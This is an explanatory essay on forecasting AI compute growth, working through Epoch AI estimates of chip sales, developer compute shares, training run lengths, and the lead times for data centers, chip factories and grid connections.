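# Forecasting AI progress when data centers take years to build

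## Why a forecast of AI progress needs a forecast of construction

Many quantitative forecasts of AI progress start from compute, the computing power used to build and run AI systems. The compute used in the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) judged in the second *International AI Safety Report* that such growth is technically feasible until around 2030. A forecaster can extend this trend by a few years and ask what kind of system that much compute would produce.

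An AI chip does nothing until someone installs it in a data center with cooling and electricity. So installed compute, meaning all the AI chips in operation at a given date, cannot exceed the capacity of the data centers that hold it. Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch* reports that investors and developers now talk of a "compute crunch", in which demand for AI grows faster than companies can build and power data centers.

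A forecast can assume that compute grows faster than companies can build data centers, and users' demand for compute can also grow faster than that. According to Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026), Google and the industry as a whole process about ten times as many tokens each year (a token is the small piece of text that a language model reads or writes), while the world's capacity to serve a model of fixed size grows 3.4-fold. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that maintains public databases on AI hardware, treats token counts as an imperfect proxy for demand. The counts include only tokens that providers served, so they cannot show how much demand went unmet.

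A single developer's compute can also grow faster than the world's if the developer takes a larger share of the supply. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI roughly quadrupled its compute in both 2024 and 2025. The world's stock tripled in 2025. A developer's headroom is how much further it can grow this way. Chips can also arrive before there is power for them. Chipmakers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million Nvidia H100s by the end of 2025, but probably only 12 to 16 million were running. That range is based on a guess that chips take three to six months to go from sale to operation.

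These gaps close in different ways. A developer can no longer increase its share, idle chips eventually get power, users pay more or settle for smaller models, and the forecaster's curve turns out to be wrong.

### Quantities and units

The basic unit of compute is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. A training run's size is measured in total FLOP and a chip's speed in FLOP per second, so the size of a run depends on the combined speed of its chips and how long they run. Meta trained the language model Llama 3.1 405B on 16,000 H100 chips for 72 days, according to a 2024 Epoch AI study of the limits to scaling. An H100 can perform about 10^15 FLOP per second at the precision Meta used, so the cluster could have performed about 10^26 FLOP in 72 days, or 6.2 million seconds. The run used 4 × 10^25 FLOP, which means the chips averaged about 40% of their rated speed.

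Analysts add up different chips by converting them into H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* divides a chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by that of the H100. A Google TPUv7 is about 2.3 times as fast, so a million of them count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents. Because this measure uses peak speed, it fits some work better than others. When a model writes text, the chips' arithmetic units often sit partly idle while they wait for data from memory. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that capacity for agentic work, in which a model carries out long tasks over many steps, grew 4.6-fold in a year when 8-bit compute grew 2.6-fold. Counting only H100-equivalents would have understated that growth by a factor of almost 1.8.

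Developers use training compute to make models, experimental compute to test research ideas, and inference compute to run finished models for users. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates these uses for the largest developers. The same chips can often move between uses. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* points out that a developer can therefore keep its training runs growing faster than its total compute for a year or two by giving training a larger share.

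Installed compute is a stock, while new compute, the capacity of the chips that companies sell or add in a quarter or a year, is a flow. Chips stay in service for several years, so the stock can keep growing even when the flow does not. Mistaking flat sales for flat compute is a common cause of large forecasting errors. Cumulative sales, which were 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, can serve as a stand-in for the stock. If the stock tripled that year, chipmakers added about 13 million to a base of just under 7 million. If they sell another 13 million in 2026, sales growth is zero, but the stock still rises by two thirds, to 33 million. If sales instead grow 2.5-fold, the stock reaches about 53 million, or 2.7 times its level at the end of 2025.

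### The arithmetic of doubling times

Some sources give growth as a doubling time and others as a yearly factor. One formula converts the first into the second:

yearly factor = 2^(12 / doubling time in months)

Epoch AI estimates that the record for compute in a single data center has doubled every seven months since August 2024. It also reports that new compute worldwide has doubled every nine months since 2024. The record for power capacity in a single data center has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*.

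| Doubling time | Yearly factor | Growth over three years |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 3.3x | 35x |
| 9 months | 2.5x | 16x |
| 10 months | 2.3x | 12x |

If two trends start at the same level, one that doubles every seven months will be ahead of one that doubles every ten months by a factor of almost three after three years. The doubling time in months is 12 divided by the base-2 logarithm of the yearly growth factor. Growth of 4x a year therefore means a doubling every six months, and 10x a year means one about every 3.6 months.

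*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the number of chips in leading systems and the performance of each chip both grew 1.6-fold a year. Multiplying the two gives 2.56-fold yearly growth in compute, or a doubling in roughly nine months. Similarly, if the record site's compute grows 3.3-fold a year and its power 2.3-fold, compute per unit of power must be growing about 1.4-fold. Better chips let a building hold more compute on the same electricity, so growth in compute depends only partly on construction.

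The calculation also includes algorithmic progress, which is software improvement that gives the same capability for less compute. Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by that gain. Bengio and colleagues report that studies of language models put algorithmic progress at around 3x a year but are consistent with anything from 2x to 6x. If physical compute grows 2.5x a year, effective compute grows 7.5x on the central estimate, with a range from 5x to 15x. The uncertainty about software is much larger than the difference between any two rows of the table.

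The multiplication treats hardware and software as independent, but they may not be, because researchers need compute to test new algorithms. That dependence is the main objection to software-only acceleration, the idea that AI could improve AI software fast enough to speed up progress without more hardware. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), which Forethought published as a rough research note, argues that the objection is unconvincing.

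Effective compute is still an input. One common measure of output is the time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that a model can complete at a given success rate. Bengio and colleagues put the time horizon of 2025 systems at about 30 minutes for software tasks at an 80% success rate, after six years of doubling roughly every seven months. A time horizon has to be reported with its success rate because the same model can complete longer tasks at a 50% success rate than at 80%.

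### From a decision to a model in use

Lead time is the time between deciding to build something and being able to use it. For example, a developer might decide to train a model too large for its current data centers.

Expansion needs money first, and investors seldom fund a thousandfold increase at once. In its analysis of lead times, Epoch AI expects them to pay for perhaps a tenfold step, then look at the returns before deciding whether to fund another. Slow construction therefore also delays the evidence investors need to fund the next step.

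Developers can get chips faster than most other things a data center needs. They can rent hundreds or a few thousand within days, and buying tens of thousands takes about half a year. Installing them in a finished hall adds weeks to months. Chips take longer to get when the factories that make them are short of capacity, because a major factory upgrade takes about two years and a new cutting-edge plant takes four to five.

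Gigawatt-scale data centers take from just over a year to about 3.6 years to go from construction to operation, according to GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026). Abilene, Texas, the most advanced site in OpenAI's Stargate program, falls within that range. Construction began there in the second quarter of 2024. Using satellite images and other records, Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) estimates that four of the eight buildings were running by April 2026, with 0.6 of the planned 1.2 gigawatts. Once a building's roof is finished, Epoch AI assumes another 150 days for interior fitting, racks and networking, and longer if cooling or power is missing. xAI's Colossus, which took 122 days in all, is a famous outlier.

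Getting power can take longer still. The wait for a utility connection rose from 12–18 months in 2022 to four years or more, according to Electrical Contractor's *How long does it take to power a data center*, and large transformers alone take two to four years. Developers avoid the wait by generating their own electricity. At least three of the seven Stargate sites will do this with natural gas, which probably saves time and raises the cost.

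Training a model takes less time than building a data center. Llama 3.1 405B trained for 72 days, which is typical of its generation. Epoch AI finds that frontier training runs have lengthened by about 40% a year, but it sees little economic sense in runs longer than nine months.

Releasing a model requires no new construction, but serving it to users requires chips. The model processes the whole input of each request before producing its answer token by token, and long inputs take a lot of computation. Epoch AI estimates that the world's Nvidia Blackwell chips in late 2025 could have produced 20 billion output tokens a second from a large open model if requests were short, but only 500 million if they were very long. Adoption also takes time. Coding assistants spread among software developers within one to four years, while diagnostic systems in healthcare often take three to five years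 after they match human accuracy in research settings.

Many of these steps overlap, so adding up their durations overstates the total time. Suppose a developer decides to go ahead in January 2027, and chips take half a year, the building two years, the grid connection four years and training six months. Done one after another, these steps would take seven years, and the model would be ready in January 2034. But a sensible developer orders the chips and applies for power during construction, so the date depends on the slowest step before training. The model would then be ready in mid-2031 with the grid connection, or in mid-2029 with on-site generation that is ready when the building is. If the developer already had an empty, powered hall, it could finish training in January 2028.

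### Extending a trend or adding up projects

A forecaster can estimate future compute by extending a measured growth rate, or by listing the data centers under construction and adding up their capacities and dates. Epoch AI did both for the largest single site and got different answers. Its trend, fitted to ten past records, grows 3.3-fold a year and reaches about 2.9 million H100-equivalents in July 2027. The project list gives 1.1 million for that date, because Epoch AI knows of no site that will clearly surpass SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 before the second half of that year. Epoch AI then expects a return to trend, with Meta's Hyperion site at 3.7 million in January 2028. The extended trend would reach about 5.3 million by then, so the list would still be about 30% below it.

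A trend line doesn't show pauses like this one, and it can be based on very little data. When Epoch AI varied its ten data points within their likely errors and refitted the line a thousand times, most results fell between 2.3x and 5.1x a year, which means a doubling time of between five and ten months. Growth rates can also change. New compute worldwide grew about sixfold in 2023 but has grown only about 2.5-fold a year since.

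Project lists are also incomplete. Epoch AI's list covered only about 26% of the world's AI compute in March 2026 and 44% by September, after an expansion. Lists also show fewer projects opening more than a couple of years ahead, because companies have not yet announced most of them. A forecaster who mistakes this drop for a slowdown will be too pessimistic. Listed opening dates, however, tend to be too early, because delays are more common than early finishes. For example, in April 2026 Epoch AI expected the Abilene data center to reach full capacity in the third quarter, but the list used for its June analysis gave the date as 1 November.

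When one company changes its building plans, the forecast for that company changes, but the forecast for the world may barely be affected. For example, OpenAI dropped an expansion at Abilene, and Microsoft took on a 900-megawatt site next door.

Large sites take a year or more to build, so most of the big ones that will be running a year from now are already visible in satellite images. A forecast for the next year should therefore give more weight to the list of projects than to the trend. Longer forecasts have to rely on the trend, checked against what builders could physically supply. Epoch AI took this approach in a 2024 study, which extended growth of 4x a year to 2030 and examined whether power, chips, data and the speed of communication between chips would allow it. Epoch concluded that they probably would, and that power would be the first limit reached.

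The forecaster therefore starts by comparing growth rates to find out what is outpacing supply and how long that can continue. Lead times for power, buildings and chips then set the earliest date more supply can arrive, and announced projects, reduced to allow for delays and cancellations, give the expected capacity. The forecaster next estimates how much capability growth will slow when compute growth slows, and then how much of that loss better algorithms can offset. Use must be forecast too, because training a model once takes far less capacity than serving everyone who wants it. Finally, the forecaster combines these estimates and tests the method on older forecasts whose dates have passed.

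## Comparing growth rates and finding how long a gap can last

Most public measurements of AI hardware growth come from Epoch AI. Many start from the same estimates of chip sales, so an error in those estimates would affect several growth rates. The table lists the main measurements. Hyperscalers are the companies, such as Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta, that own the largest data centers. Capital spending is what they pay for buildings and equipment.

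| Quantity | Yearly growth | Years covered | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute of the largest training runs | 4–5x | up to early 2025 | Epoch AI, May 2026 |
| OpenAI's power capacity | 3x, then 3.2x | 2024, then 2025 | Epoch AI, May 2026 |
| OpenAI's compute | about 4x | 2024 and 2025 | Epoch AI, September 2026 |
| World installed compute | about 3x | 2025 | Epoch AI, May 2026 |
| New compute worldwide | 2.5x | since 2024 | Epoch AI, October 2026 |
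| Compute of leading supercomputers | 2.5x | 2019 to early 2025 | *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, April 2025 |
| Largest single site, by compute | 3.3x | August 2024 to May 2026 | Epoch AI, June 2026 |
| Largest single site, by power | 2.3x | since mid-2024 | Epoch AI, September 2026 |
| Hyperscalers' capital spending | 1.7x | 2025, similar growth planned for 2026 | Epoch AI, May 2026 |
| Compute spending of Anthropic and OpenAI | 4x and 3x | since 2023 for Anthropic | Epoch AI, November 2026 |

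The leading developers' compute has grown faster than the world's. The growth figure for training runs has the weakest support, because there is little data on closed models after early 2025. The nearest substitute for that data is OpenAI's total compute. OpenAI disclosed a power capacity of 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 at the end of 2024 and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Because its chips also improved, its compute roughly quadrupled each year. That is consistent with the compute used in training runs still growing 4x a year, but OpenAI could also have used the extra chips for something else.

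### Stocks and flows

Chipmakers sold 2.7 times as much compute in 2025 as in 2024, and installed compute tripled. The two growth rates converge if sales grow at a steady rate. For example, if sales grow 2.5x a year from 2026, the total sold to date grows 2.7x in 2026, 2.6x in 2027 and 2.5x in 2028. So 2.5x is a reasonable long-run rate for installed compute too, though slightly low for 2026.

When sales growth slows, growth in the total stock slows more gradually. If sales growth dropped to 1.7x a year at the start of 2026, the stock would still grow 2.1x that year and 1.9x the next.

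A growth rate labeled as growth in total capacity may actually be growth in sales. For example, Epoch AI earlier estimated that "total available computing capacity" was growing 3.3x a year, but it had fitted that trend line to quarterly sales.

The same confusion is possible with money. Capital spending is a flow because it pays for new chips and buildings. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their compute, and a year's rent covers every chip they use, old or new, so their compute spending depends on the stock of chips they use. Anthropic's spending, which grows 4x a year, is therefore better compared with installed compute, after allowing for changes in rental prices. Hyperscalers' capital spending grows 1.7x a year, but the ratio of the two growth rates, 2.4, doesn't measure how much faster Anthropic grows than supply.

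### The years a trend covers

A second problem with the 3.3x estimate was that its data began in 2022, so it included the sixfold jump of 2023, after ChatGPT's release. The newer estimate of 2.5x leaves that year out. A forecaster who used 3.3x for the next three years would predict 2.3 times as much new compute in the third year as one who used 2.5x.

The 90% confidence interval on the older estimate ran from 2.7x to 4.1x, which doesn't include the newer figure. Such an interval measures how closely the data fit one straight line on a logarithmic chart, and doesn't allow for the growth rate changing.

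Growth in new compute may have slowed further since 2024. Epoch AI sees some signs of this, but they are not statistically significant. They could also reflect a lull between chip generations, since Nvidia had not recorded any sales of its new Rubin chips by the end of July 2026. More recent data points the other way. According to Epoch AI, the total compute of the Google TPU chips shipped by Broadcom doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026. Doubling every quarter would mean 16-fold growth in a year, so neither the apparent slowdown nor the jump is a good basis for a forecast.

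A growth rate depends as much on the final date as on the first, especially for records, which stay flat between new sites. In Epoch AI's June list, the largest site has 80,000 H100-equivalents in August 2024 and 1.1 million in July 2027, after a year without an increase. That is growth of about 2.5x a year. If the final date were six months later, when Meta's Hyperion is expected to open, the rate would be 3.1x a year.

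Recent totals can also be incomplete. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put cumulative sales at more than 15 million H100-equivalents, while later estimates for the end of 2025 were about 20 million. Much of the difference is probably due to missing data, because the January 2026 version of the sales table included Nvidia's figures only up to late October. Someone who treated the difference between the two totals as growth since the first was published would mistake earlier sales for rapid new growth.

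### Dollars, watts and operations

Money, power and compute grow at different rates even when they describe the same chips. According to Epoch AI, chips have become about 30% more cost-effective each year, so capital spending that grows 1.7x a year should buy about 1.7 × 1.3 = 2.2 times as much new compute each year. The measured figure is 2.5x, which is reasonably close given that hyperscalers also spend on things other than AI and aren't the only buyers of chips. Comparing 1.7x with 2.5x without adjusting for cost-effectiveness would suggest that chip sales were growing much faster than spending.

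The price of rented compute falls too. OpenAI's cloud bill rose 2.4x, from $6.8 billion in 2024 to $16.3 billion in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). Its compute grew about 4.5x between the end of 2024 and the end of 2025. The growth rates differ partly because the bills are full-year totals while the compute figures are year-end levels, and partly because each dollar rented more compute.

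Power figures also need checking because sources measure power at different points. An H100 chip is rated at 700 watts. It needs 1,275 watts with its share of the server, and about 1,450 with networking and other computing equipment, which is its IT power. Cooling and losses in power distribution bring the facility total to about 1,750 watts, or 2.5 times the chip's rating, according to Epoch AI. A gigawatt could therefore mean 1.4 million H100s by chip rating, 690,000 by IT power or 570,000 by facility power. Epoch AI gives a 90% probability that OpenAI's disclosed gigawatts refer to IT power. If they refer to whole facilities, OpenAI has less compute than Epoch estimates.

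Chip type also changes the conversion from power to compute. In Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), the largest site is the one Amazon built for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, with about 1,037 megawatts of IT power. SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 has less power, about 946 megawatts, but more compute, about 1.1 million H100-equivalents. New Carlisle runs on Amazon's Trainium2 chips, which provide about 750 H100-equivalents per megawatt, so it would have about 780,000 if it used only those chips. The ranking by power is uncertain, since Epoch expects only 80% of its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

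A training run's compute depends on how long the run lasts as well as on the site's capacity, so growth in capacity can't be compared directly with growth in training runs. If the largest site grows 3.3x a year and runs get 1.4 times longer each year, a developer that trains on the whole site can increase its training compute 4.6x a year. That is within the range of 4–5x a year for the largest runs, although the data on sites and runs cover different years and a large site might not serve as a single training cluster.

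### Compute per watt

The two single-site records imply that compute per watt grows about 1.4x a year. To turn that into a doubling time, subtract the doublings per month of power from those of compute:

1/7 − 1/10 = 3/70

Compute per watt therefore doubles every 70/3, or about 23, months.

This estimate is rough, because errors in the data could put the growth of site compute anywhere from 2.3x to 5.1x a year. Dividing by the 2.3x growth in power means compute per watt could be anywhere from flat to growing 2.2x a year. Other data narrows the range. In *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, the power needs of leading systems doubled every year while their compute grew about 2.5x, so compute per watt grew just under 1.3x. Chip specifications imply a similar rate. Using Epoch AI's figures for IT power, a megawatt of H100s provides 690 H100-equivalents and a megawatt of Nvidia's newer GB200s provides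 1,210. The chips went on sale a little over two years apart, so this 1.76x gain works out to about 1.3x a year.

A forecaster who knows only a company's planned power can estimate its annual growth in compute by multiplying its annual growth in power by 1.3 to 1.4. For example, OpenAI expects its capacity to reach "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027. If that means 12 gigawatts at the end of the year, its power will grow 2.5x a year from the end of 2025, and its compute 3.3x to 3.5x. Compute won't grow smoothly, because efficiency jumps when a new generation of chips arrives.

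### How much of the world's compute the leading developers use

In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI and Anthropic together had 15–20% of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025. It calculated the figures for OpenAI, Anthropic and the world separately.

Epoch AI estimated OpenAI's computing capacity from its disclosed power capacity. It assumed that the chips OpenAI added each year matched the mix of Nvidia's sales, allowing for an installation delay, and divided the added power by what each type of chip needs. This gave 1.74 million H100-equivalents. A second method, based on OpenAI's cloud bill and typical rental prices, gave 1.64 million.

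Anthropic's computing capacity is less well known. OpenAI told its investors in a memo that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts, but a competitor has reasons to distort such a figure. Epoch AI assumed that about half of this power ran Trainium2 chips and estimated a total of 1.19 million H100-equivalents. New Carlisle alone accounted for about 470,000, which makes a total of around a million plausible. But Anthropic's cloud bill was only 42% of OpenAI's, while its power was about three quarters of OpenAI's according to the memo. Anthropic might have paid less for its chips, or added most of them late in the year.

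For the world total, Epoch AI used its estimate of 12 to 16 million running H100-equivalents. That estimate depends on how long chips take to install, and there is little direct evidence on this. The cloud company CoreWeave reported an installation time of about three months in May 2025 and "within weeks" by late that year, but heat problems delayed many GB200 installations by months in early 2025.

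In September Epoch AI published estimates for five developers. The last column divides them by 16 million.

| Developer | H100-equivalents, end of 2025 | 90% range | Share of world |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 10% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | 6% |
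| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | 4% |

On these numbers, OpenAI and Anthropic together had 18% of the world's compute, or 24% if only 12 million H100-equivalents were running. With both developers at the bottom of their ranges and 16 million running, the share would be 13%. With both at the top and 12 million running, it would be 33%. Neither extreme is likely, because all the errors would have to push the share in the same direction. The share also depends on whether OpenAI's total includes the compute Microsoft uses to run OpenAI's models for its own customers, which could add up to a quarter to that total.

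The ranges for Google DeepMind and Meta are wide because Google and Meta also use the same kinds of chips for other purposes. About half of Google's AI compute goes to its cloud business, which rents chips to outside customers and also serves Google's own models. Meta uses much of its compute to choose which posts and advertisements to show.

### How long headroom lasts

If a developer's compute grows faster than the world's, its share rises by the ratio of the two growth rates each year. The time until it reaches a given share is therefore:

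t = ln(final share / starting share) / ln(developer growth / world growth)

In Epoch AI's example, two developers start with a combined 20% of the world's compute and quadruple their compute each year while the world's total triples. Their share doubles in about 2.4 years and reaches 80% after ln(4) / ln(4/3), or 4.8 years. If the world's compute grows only 2.5x a year, in line with recent chip sales, they reach 80% in about 3 years. Counting from the end of 2025, headroom would run out in late 2030 in the first case and around the end of 2028 in the second.

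| Change in share | Years at 4x against 3x | Years at 4x against 2.5x |
|---|---|---|
| 15% to 80% | 5.8 | 3.6 |
| 20% to 80% | 4.8 | 2.9 |
| 25% to 80% | 4.0 | 2.5 |
| 20% to 50% | 3.2 | 1.9 |
| 38% to 80% (all five developers) | 2.6 | 1.6 |

Uncertainty about the starting share changes the answer by a year or less. The growth rates matter much more, especially when they are close together. Epoch AI's two methods agree on OpenAI's compute at the end of 2025 but not at the end of 2024, when the power method gives 384,000 H100-equivalents and the spending method gives 506,000. OpenAI's growth in 2025 was therefore 4.5x by the power method and 3.2x by the spending method. If two developers grew 3.2x a year while the world's compute grew 3x, they would need more than 21 years to go from a 20% share to 80%. Epoch prefers the power method because OpenAI disclosed its year-end capacity directly,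 whereas estimating that capacity from a year's spending requires more assumptions. Even so, an estimate of headroom should come with a range of growth rates.

The final share is also a choice, and 80% is probably too high for two companies. If the world's compute grows 3x a year and the two leaders' compute grows 4x, everyone else's grows 2.75x in the first year but can grow only 1.5x in the last year before the leaders reach 80%. If the world's compute grows 2.5x a year, everyone else's has to stop growing in that last year. Google and Meta, which own about a third of the world's AI compute, would have to give up much of it to the leaders, and so would many smaller users. With a limit of 50%, headroom lasts only two to three years from the end of 2025, and nearly one of those years has passed.

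Companies do give up compute at the right price. In May 2026, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month to rent all of SpaceXAI's Colossus 1 (about 280,000 H100-equivalents) and part of Colossus 2. Colossus 1 alone added almost a quarter to the compute Anthropic had at the end of 2025, without increasing the world's supply. But long-term contracts tie up much of the remaining capacity, and hourly chip rental prices had already risen about 30% in 2026 when Epoch AI wrote about the deal that May, so buying a larger share gets more expensive well before the formula reaches its limit.

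Once the headroom is gone, a developer's compute can still grow, but only as fast as the world's, which would be a large slowdown from 4x to 2.5x a year. For the leaders to keep growing 4x a year, the whole industry would have to grow that fast. Epoch AI calculates that capital spending, already approaching $1 trillion a year, would then have to more than double every year, and whether anyone could finance that is a separate question.

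### Moving chips into training

A developer can also make its training runs grow faster than its total compute. The compute in a run is the product of five things:

training compute = world installed compute × developer's share × fraction of its chips used for the run × length of the run × fraction of peak speed achieved

Headroom concerns the second term. The third can rise if the developer takes chips away from users or from experiments.

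According to Epoch AI, OpenAI divided its compute about evenly between research and development (including training) and inference in 2025. Shutting down its products would therefore at most double its compute for research and training, and would cut off the revenue that pays for the chips. In 2024, most of OpenAI's research compute went to experiments and other research rather than final training runs. If that was still true in 2025, final runs used less than a quarter of OpenAI's compute.

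The headroom formula works here too. Suppose a developer raises the fraction of its chips used for final runs from 20% to 40%. The increase can sustain 4x annual growth in training compute for 2.4 years if the developer's total compute grows 3x a year, and for about a year and a half if it grows 2.5x. To keep up that growth afterward, the developer would have to take another large share of chips from its users or its researchers.

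OpenAI has recently moved in the opposite direction, giving research and development a smaller share in 2025 than in 2024. User demand is growing quickly, so anyone whose forecast relies on this reserve has to explain why a developer would turn customers away.

A developer also might not control the chips that a cloud partner uses to serve its models, so it can't always move them to training. The chips it does control are spread over many sites. The largest single site at the end of 2025 had about 470,000 H100-equivalents, roughly a quarter of OpenAI's total. Epoch AI notes that developers have trained across several campuses, but that this is uncommon and hasn't yet been done at the largest scale.

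Google and Meta can also move chips to their AI labs from elsewhere in the company. Epoch AI estimates that each lab had roughly half of its parent's operating compute at the end of 2025. Each lab could therefore almost double its compute without new chips, by taking capacity from cloud customers or the advertising business.

### Longer training runs

The length of training runs has grown about 40% a year. If training compute grew 4–5x a year over the same period, longer runs account for a fifth to a quarter of its doublings. Lengthening runs requires no extra chips, but it can't continue for long.

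Run length is limited because a longer run that must finish by a certain date has to start earlier, with older chips and algorithms. Suppose these improve together by a factor of g each year and the developer can't update them during the run. A run of L years then produces a result proportional to L / g^L, which is largest when L = 1 / ln(g). If algorithms improve 3x a year and chips 1.3x, g is 3.9 and the best length is about nine months. With the same chip progress, the best length is just over a year if algorithms improve 2x a year and about six months if they improve 6x. Developers that can add improvements during a run have less reason to stop, but a year is a sensible upper limit for a forecast.

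Llama 3.1 trained for 72 days in 2024. If run length grows 40% a year from there, the typical run would have been about four months long at the end of 2025 and would reach nine months in 2028. So at the end of 2025, lengthening runs to nine months could still slightly more than double training compute. Once runs stop getting longer, growth in training compute falls from 4–5x a year to about 3–3.5x, even if chip supply grows as before.

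Suppose that after 2025 a developer can increase its share of world compute 2.5-fold, the fraction of its chips used for final runs 1.5-fold and the length of its runs twofold. These three reserves multiply to a factor of 7.5. If training compute grows 4.5x a year while installed compute grows 2.5x, the developer uses up a factor of 1.8 each year, so the reserves last ln(7.5) / ln(1.8), or 3.4 years, until the middle of 2029. If installed compute grows 3x a year, they last five years. The developer is unlikely to use up all three at once, so the slowdown would probably come in steps, starting with whichever reserve is hardest to draw on.

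## Estimating how long power, buildings and chips take

Once a developer has used up its reserves, its compute can grow only as fast as companies add chips, buildings and power. In September 2025, Yafah Edelman and Anson Ho argued in a piece published by Epoch AI that this growth will slow too, because larger projects take longer to finish and investors want to see what one expansion earns before they pay for the next.

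Nobody knows how much revenue a thousandfold increase in compute would bring in, but it would cost at least a thousand times as much. The hardware for the second phase of xAI's Colossus cost nearly $10 billion, and a thousand times that is nearly $10 trillion. When OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, tried to raise $7 trillion in early 2024, investors and chipmakers reacted with disbelief. Investors risk far less by expanding tenfold at a time, but the lead time then limits how often they can decide to expand, and larger expansions have longer lead times.

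Epoch AI estimated the lead time at each scale from whatever a developer would have to wait for:

| What the developer waits for | Compute investment | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Renting chips | under $30 million | about 0 |
| Buying chips | $30 million to $1 billion | about half a year |
| Building a data center | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| Building a very large data center or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
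| Upgrading a chip factory | $30 billion | about 2 years |
| Building a new cutting-edge chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

Some of these estimates have better support than others. Meta waited six months for 10,000 chips when it expanded one of its research clusters. The estimate for upgrading a factory allows 12 to 18 months for delivery of the machines, mostly from the Dutch company ASML, plus time to install them and get them working well. The estimate for a new factory starts with roughly three years of construction, which is what TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced AI chips, expected for its Arizona plant. The rest allows for permits and other preparation, which is much harder to predict.

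A straight line through the midpoints of these lead times, with investment on a logarithmic scale, rises by about one year per tenfold increase. The midpoints themselves rise unevenly, by about half a year between a $3 billion data center and a $30 billion factory upgrade, and by two and a half years over the next tenfold increase. Most of the predicted slowdown therefore depends on developers needing new chip factories.

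At least one of the lead times behind the table now looks too long. In 2025 Epoch AI said Meta's Hyperion site would open in late 2029 or 2030, a lead time of four to five years. It now expects the first part to open in January 2028. Large sites open in phases, so the wait for the first usable building can be much shorter than for the whole campus.

### Checking the arithmetic

Epoch AI's example is OpenAI, which it credited with over $15 billion worth of compute in September 2025. It assumed growth of 2.2x a year, because OpenAI's yearly spending on compute had risen from about $6 billion to $13 billion. At that rate, OpenAI would have a trillion dollars' worth after:

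ln(1,000 / 15) / ln(2.2) = 5.3 years

That is early 2031, close to Epoch AI's "around 2030". Going from $15 billion to $1 trillion takes about 1.8 tenfold steps. If each step adds a year, the date moves to late 2032. Epoch AI gives around 2035, reasoning that the delays accumulate, but it doesn't show a formula.

Two calculations give dates close to 2035. The first adds the full lead time of a trillion-dollar expansion, about 4.5 years, to the 2031 date. This counts some of the delay twice, because the starting date already includes the lead time for OpenAI's first $15 billion of compute. The other calculation assumes that investors order each step only after the previous one has opened and shown results. On the fitted line, a step to $150 billion takes about 3.5 years and a step to $1 trillion about 4.3. If investors also spend a year and a half judging the first step, the second step opens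 at the start of 2035. This calculation is closer to the argument as Epoch AI describes it, but the only basis for the year and a half is that it makes the date fit.

The forecast depends heavily on whether investors wait for earlier projects to be finished before ordering more. If they don't wait, a constant lead time delays growth but doesn't slow it. Growth then slows only because the lead time increases, and the effect is fairly mild. At 2.2x a year, a tenfold increase takes 2.9 years. An extra year of lead time makes that 3.9 years, which is growth of 1.8x a year.

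Epoch AI is also inconsistent about the size of the increase. Its main estimate is that each tenfold scale-up adds a year, but when it discusses possible errors, it says the figure might be "4 months instead of 8 months", which implies a main estimate of 8 months.

| Extra lead time per tenfold | Yearly growth | Trillion dollars reached |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.2x | early 2031 |
| 4 months | 2.0x | mid-2031 |
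| 8 months | 1.9x | early 2032 |
| 1 year | 1.8x | late 2032 |
| 1 year, and each step waits for results | 1.6x | 2035 |

The starting growth rate matters as much as the lead time. OpenAI's spending on compute has more recently grown about 3x a year. At that rate, spending that starts at $15 billion would reach $1 trillion in mid-2029 with no extra delay, or in early 2031 if each tenfold increase takes an extra year.

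### Connecting to the grid

The table leaves out grid connections, which can take longer than building a new chip factory. Before a grid operator connects a large new user or power plant, it simulates the grid at peak demand, works out which lines and substations need upgrades, and gives the applicant a price. If the applicant accepts, the utility starts building the upgrades.

Grid operators take applications in order of arrival, and applying costs little, so developers file many requests for projects they may never build. According to Works in Progress' *Why American data centers can’t plug in* (2026), applicants have withdrawn 72% of the requests made since 2000. Each withdrawal can force the operator to redo its studies of projects later in the queue. Power plants' median wait rose from under 20 months in 2005 to 55 months in 2023. Requests for data centers go through a separate queue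 with a similar backlog. In October 2025, data center requests on the main Texas grid totaled 143.5 gigawatts, while the most the grid had ever supplied was 85.9.

The wait for a grid connection varies a great deal by place. In March 2025, CSIS's *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance* put the wait at up to seven years in Northern Virginia, the world's largest data center market. The utility AEP Ohio has stopped accepting new data center connections, according to NYU DRI's *Power Is the First AI Policy*.

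A grid connection also requires enough power plants to supply it. A grid's spare capacity for new users is its dependable supply minus peak demand and the reserve it must hold for emergencies. In its auction for 2027–28, PJM, the largest US grid operator, secured about 134 gigawatts of capacity. That left a reserve of 14.4% against a target of 20%, a shortfall of roughly 6.5 gigawatts.

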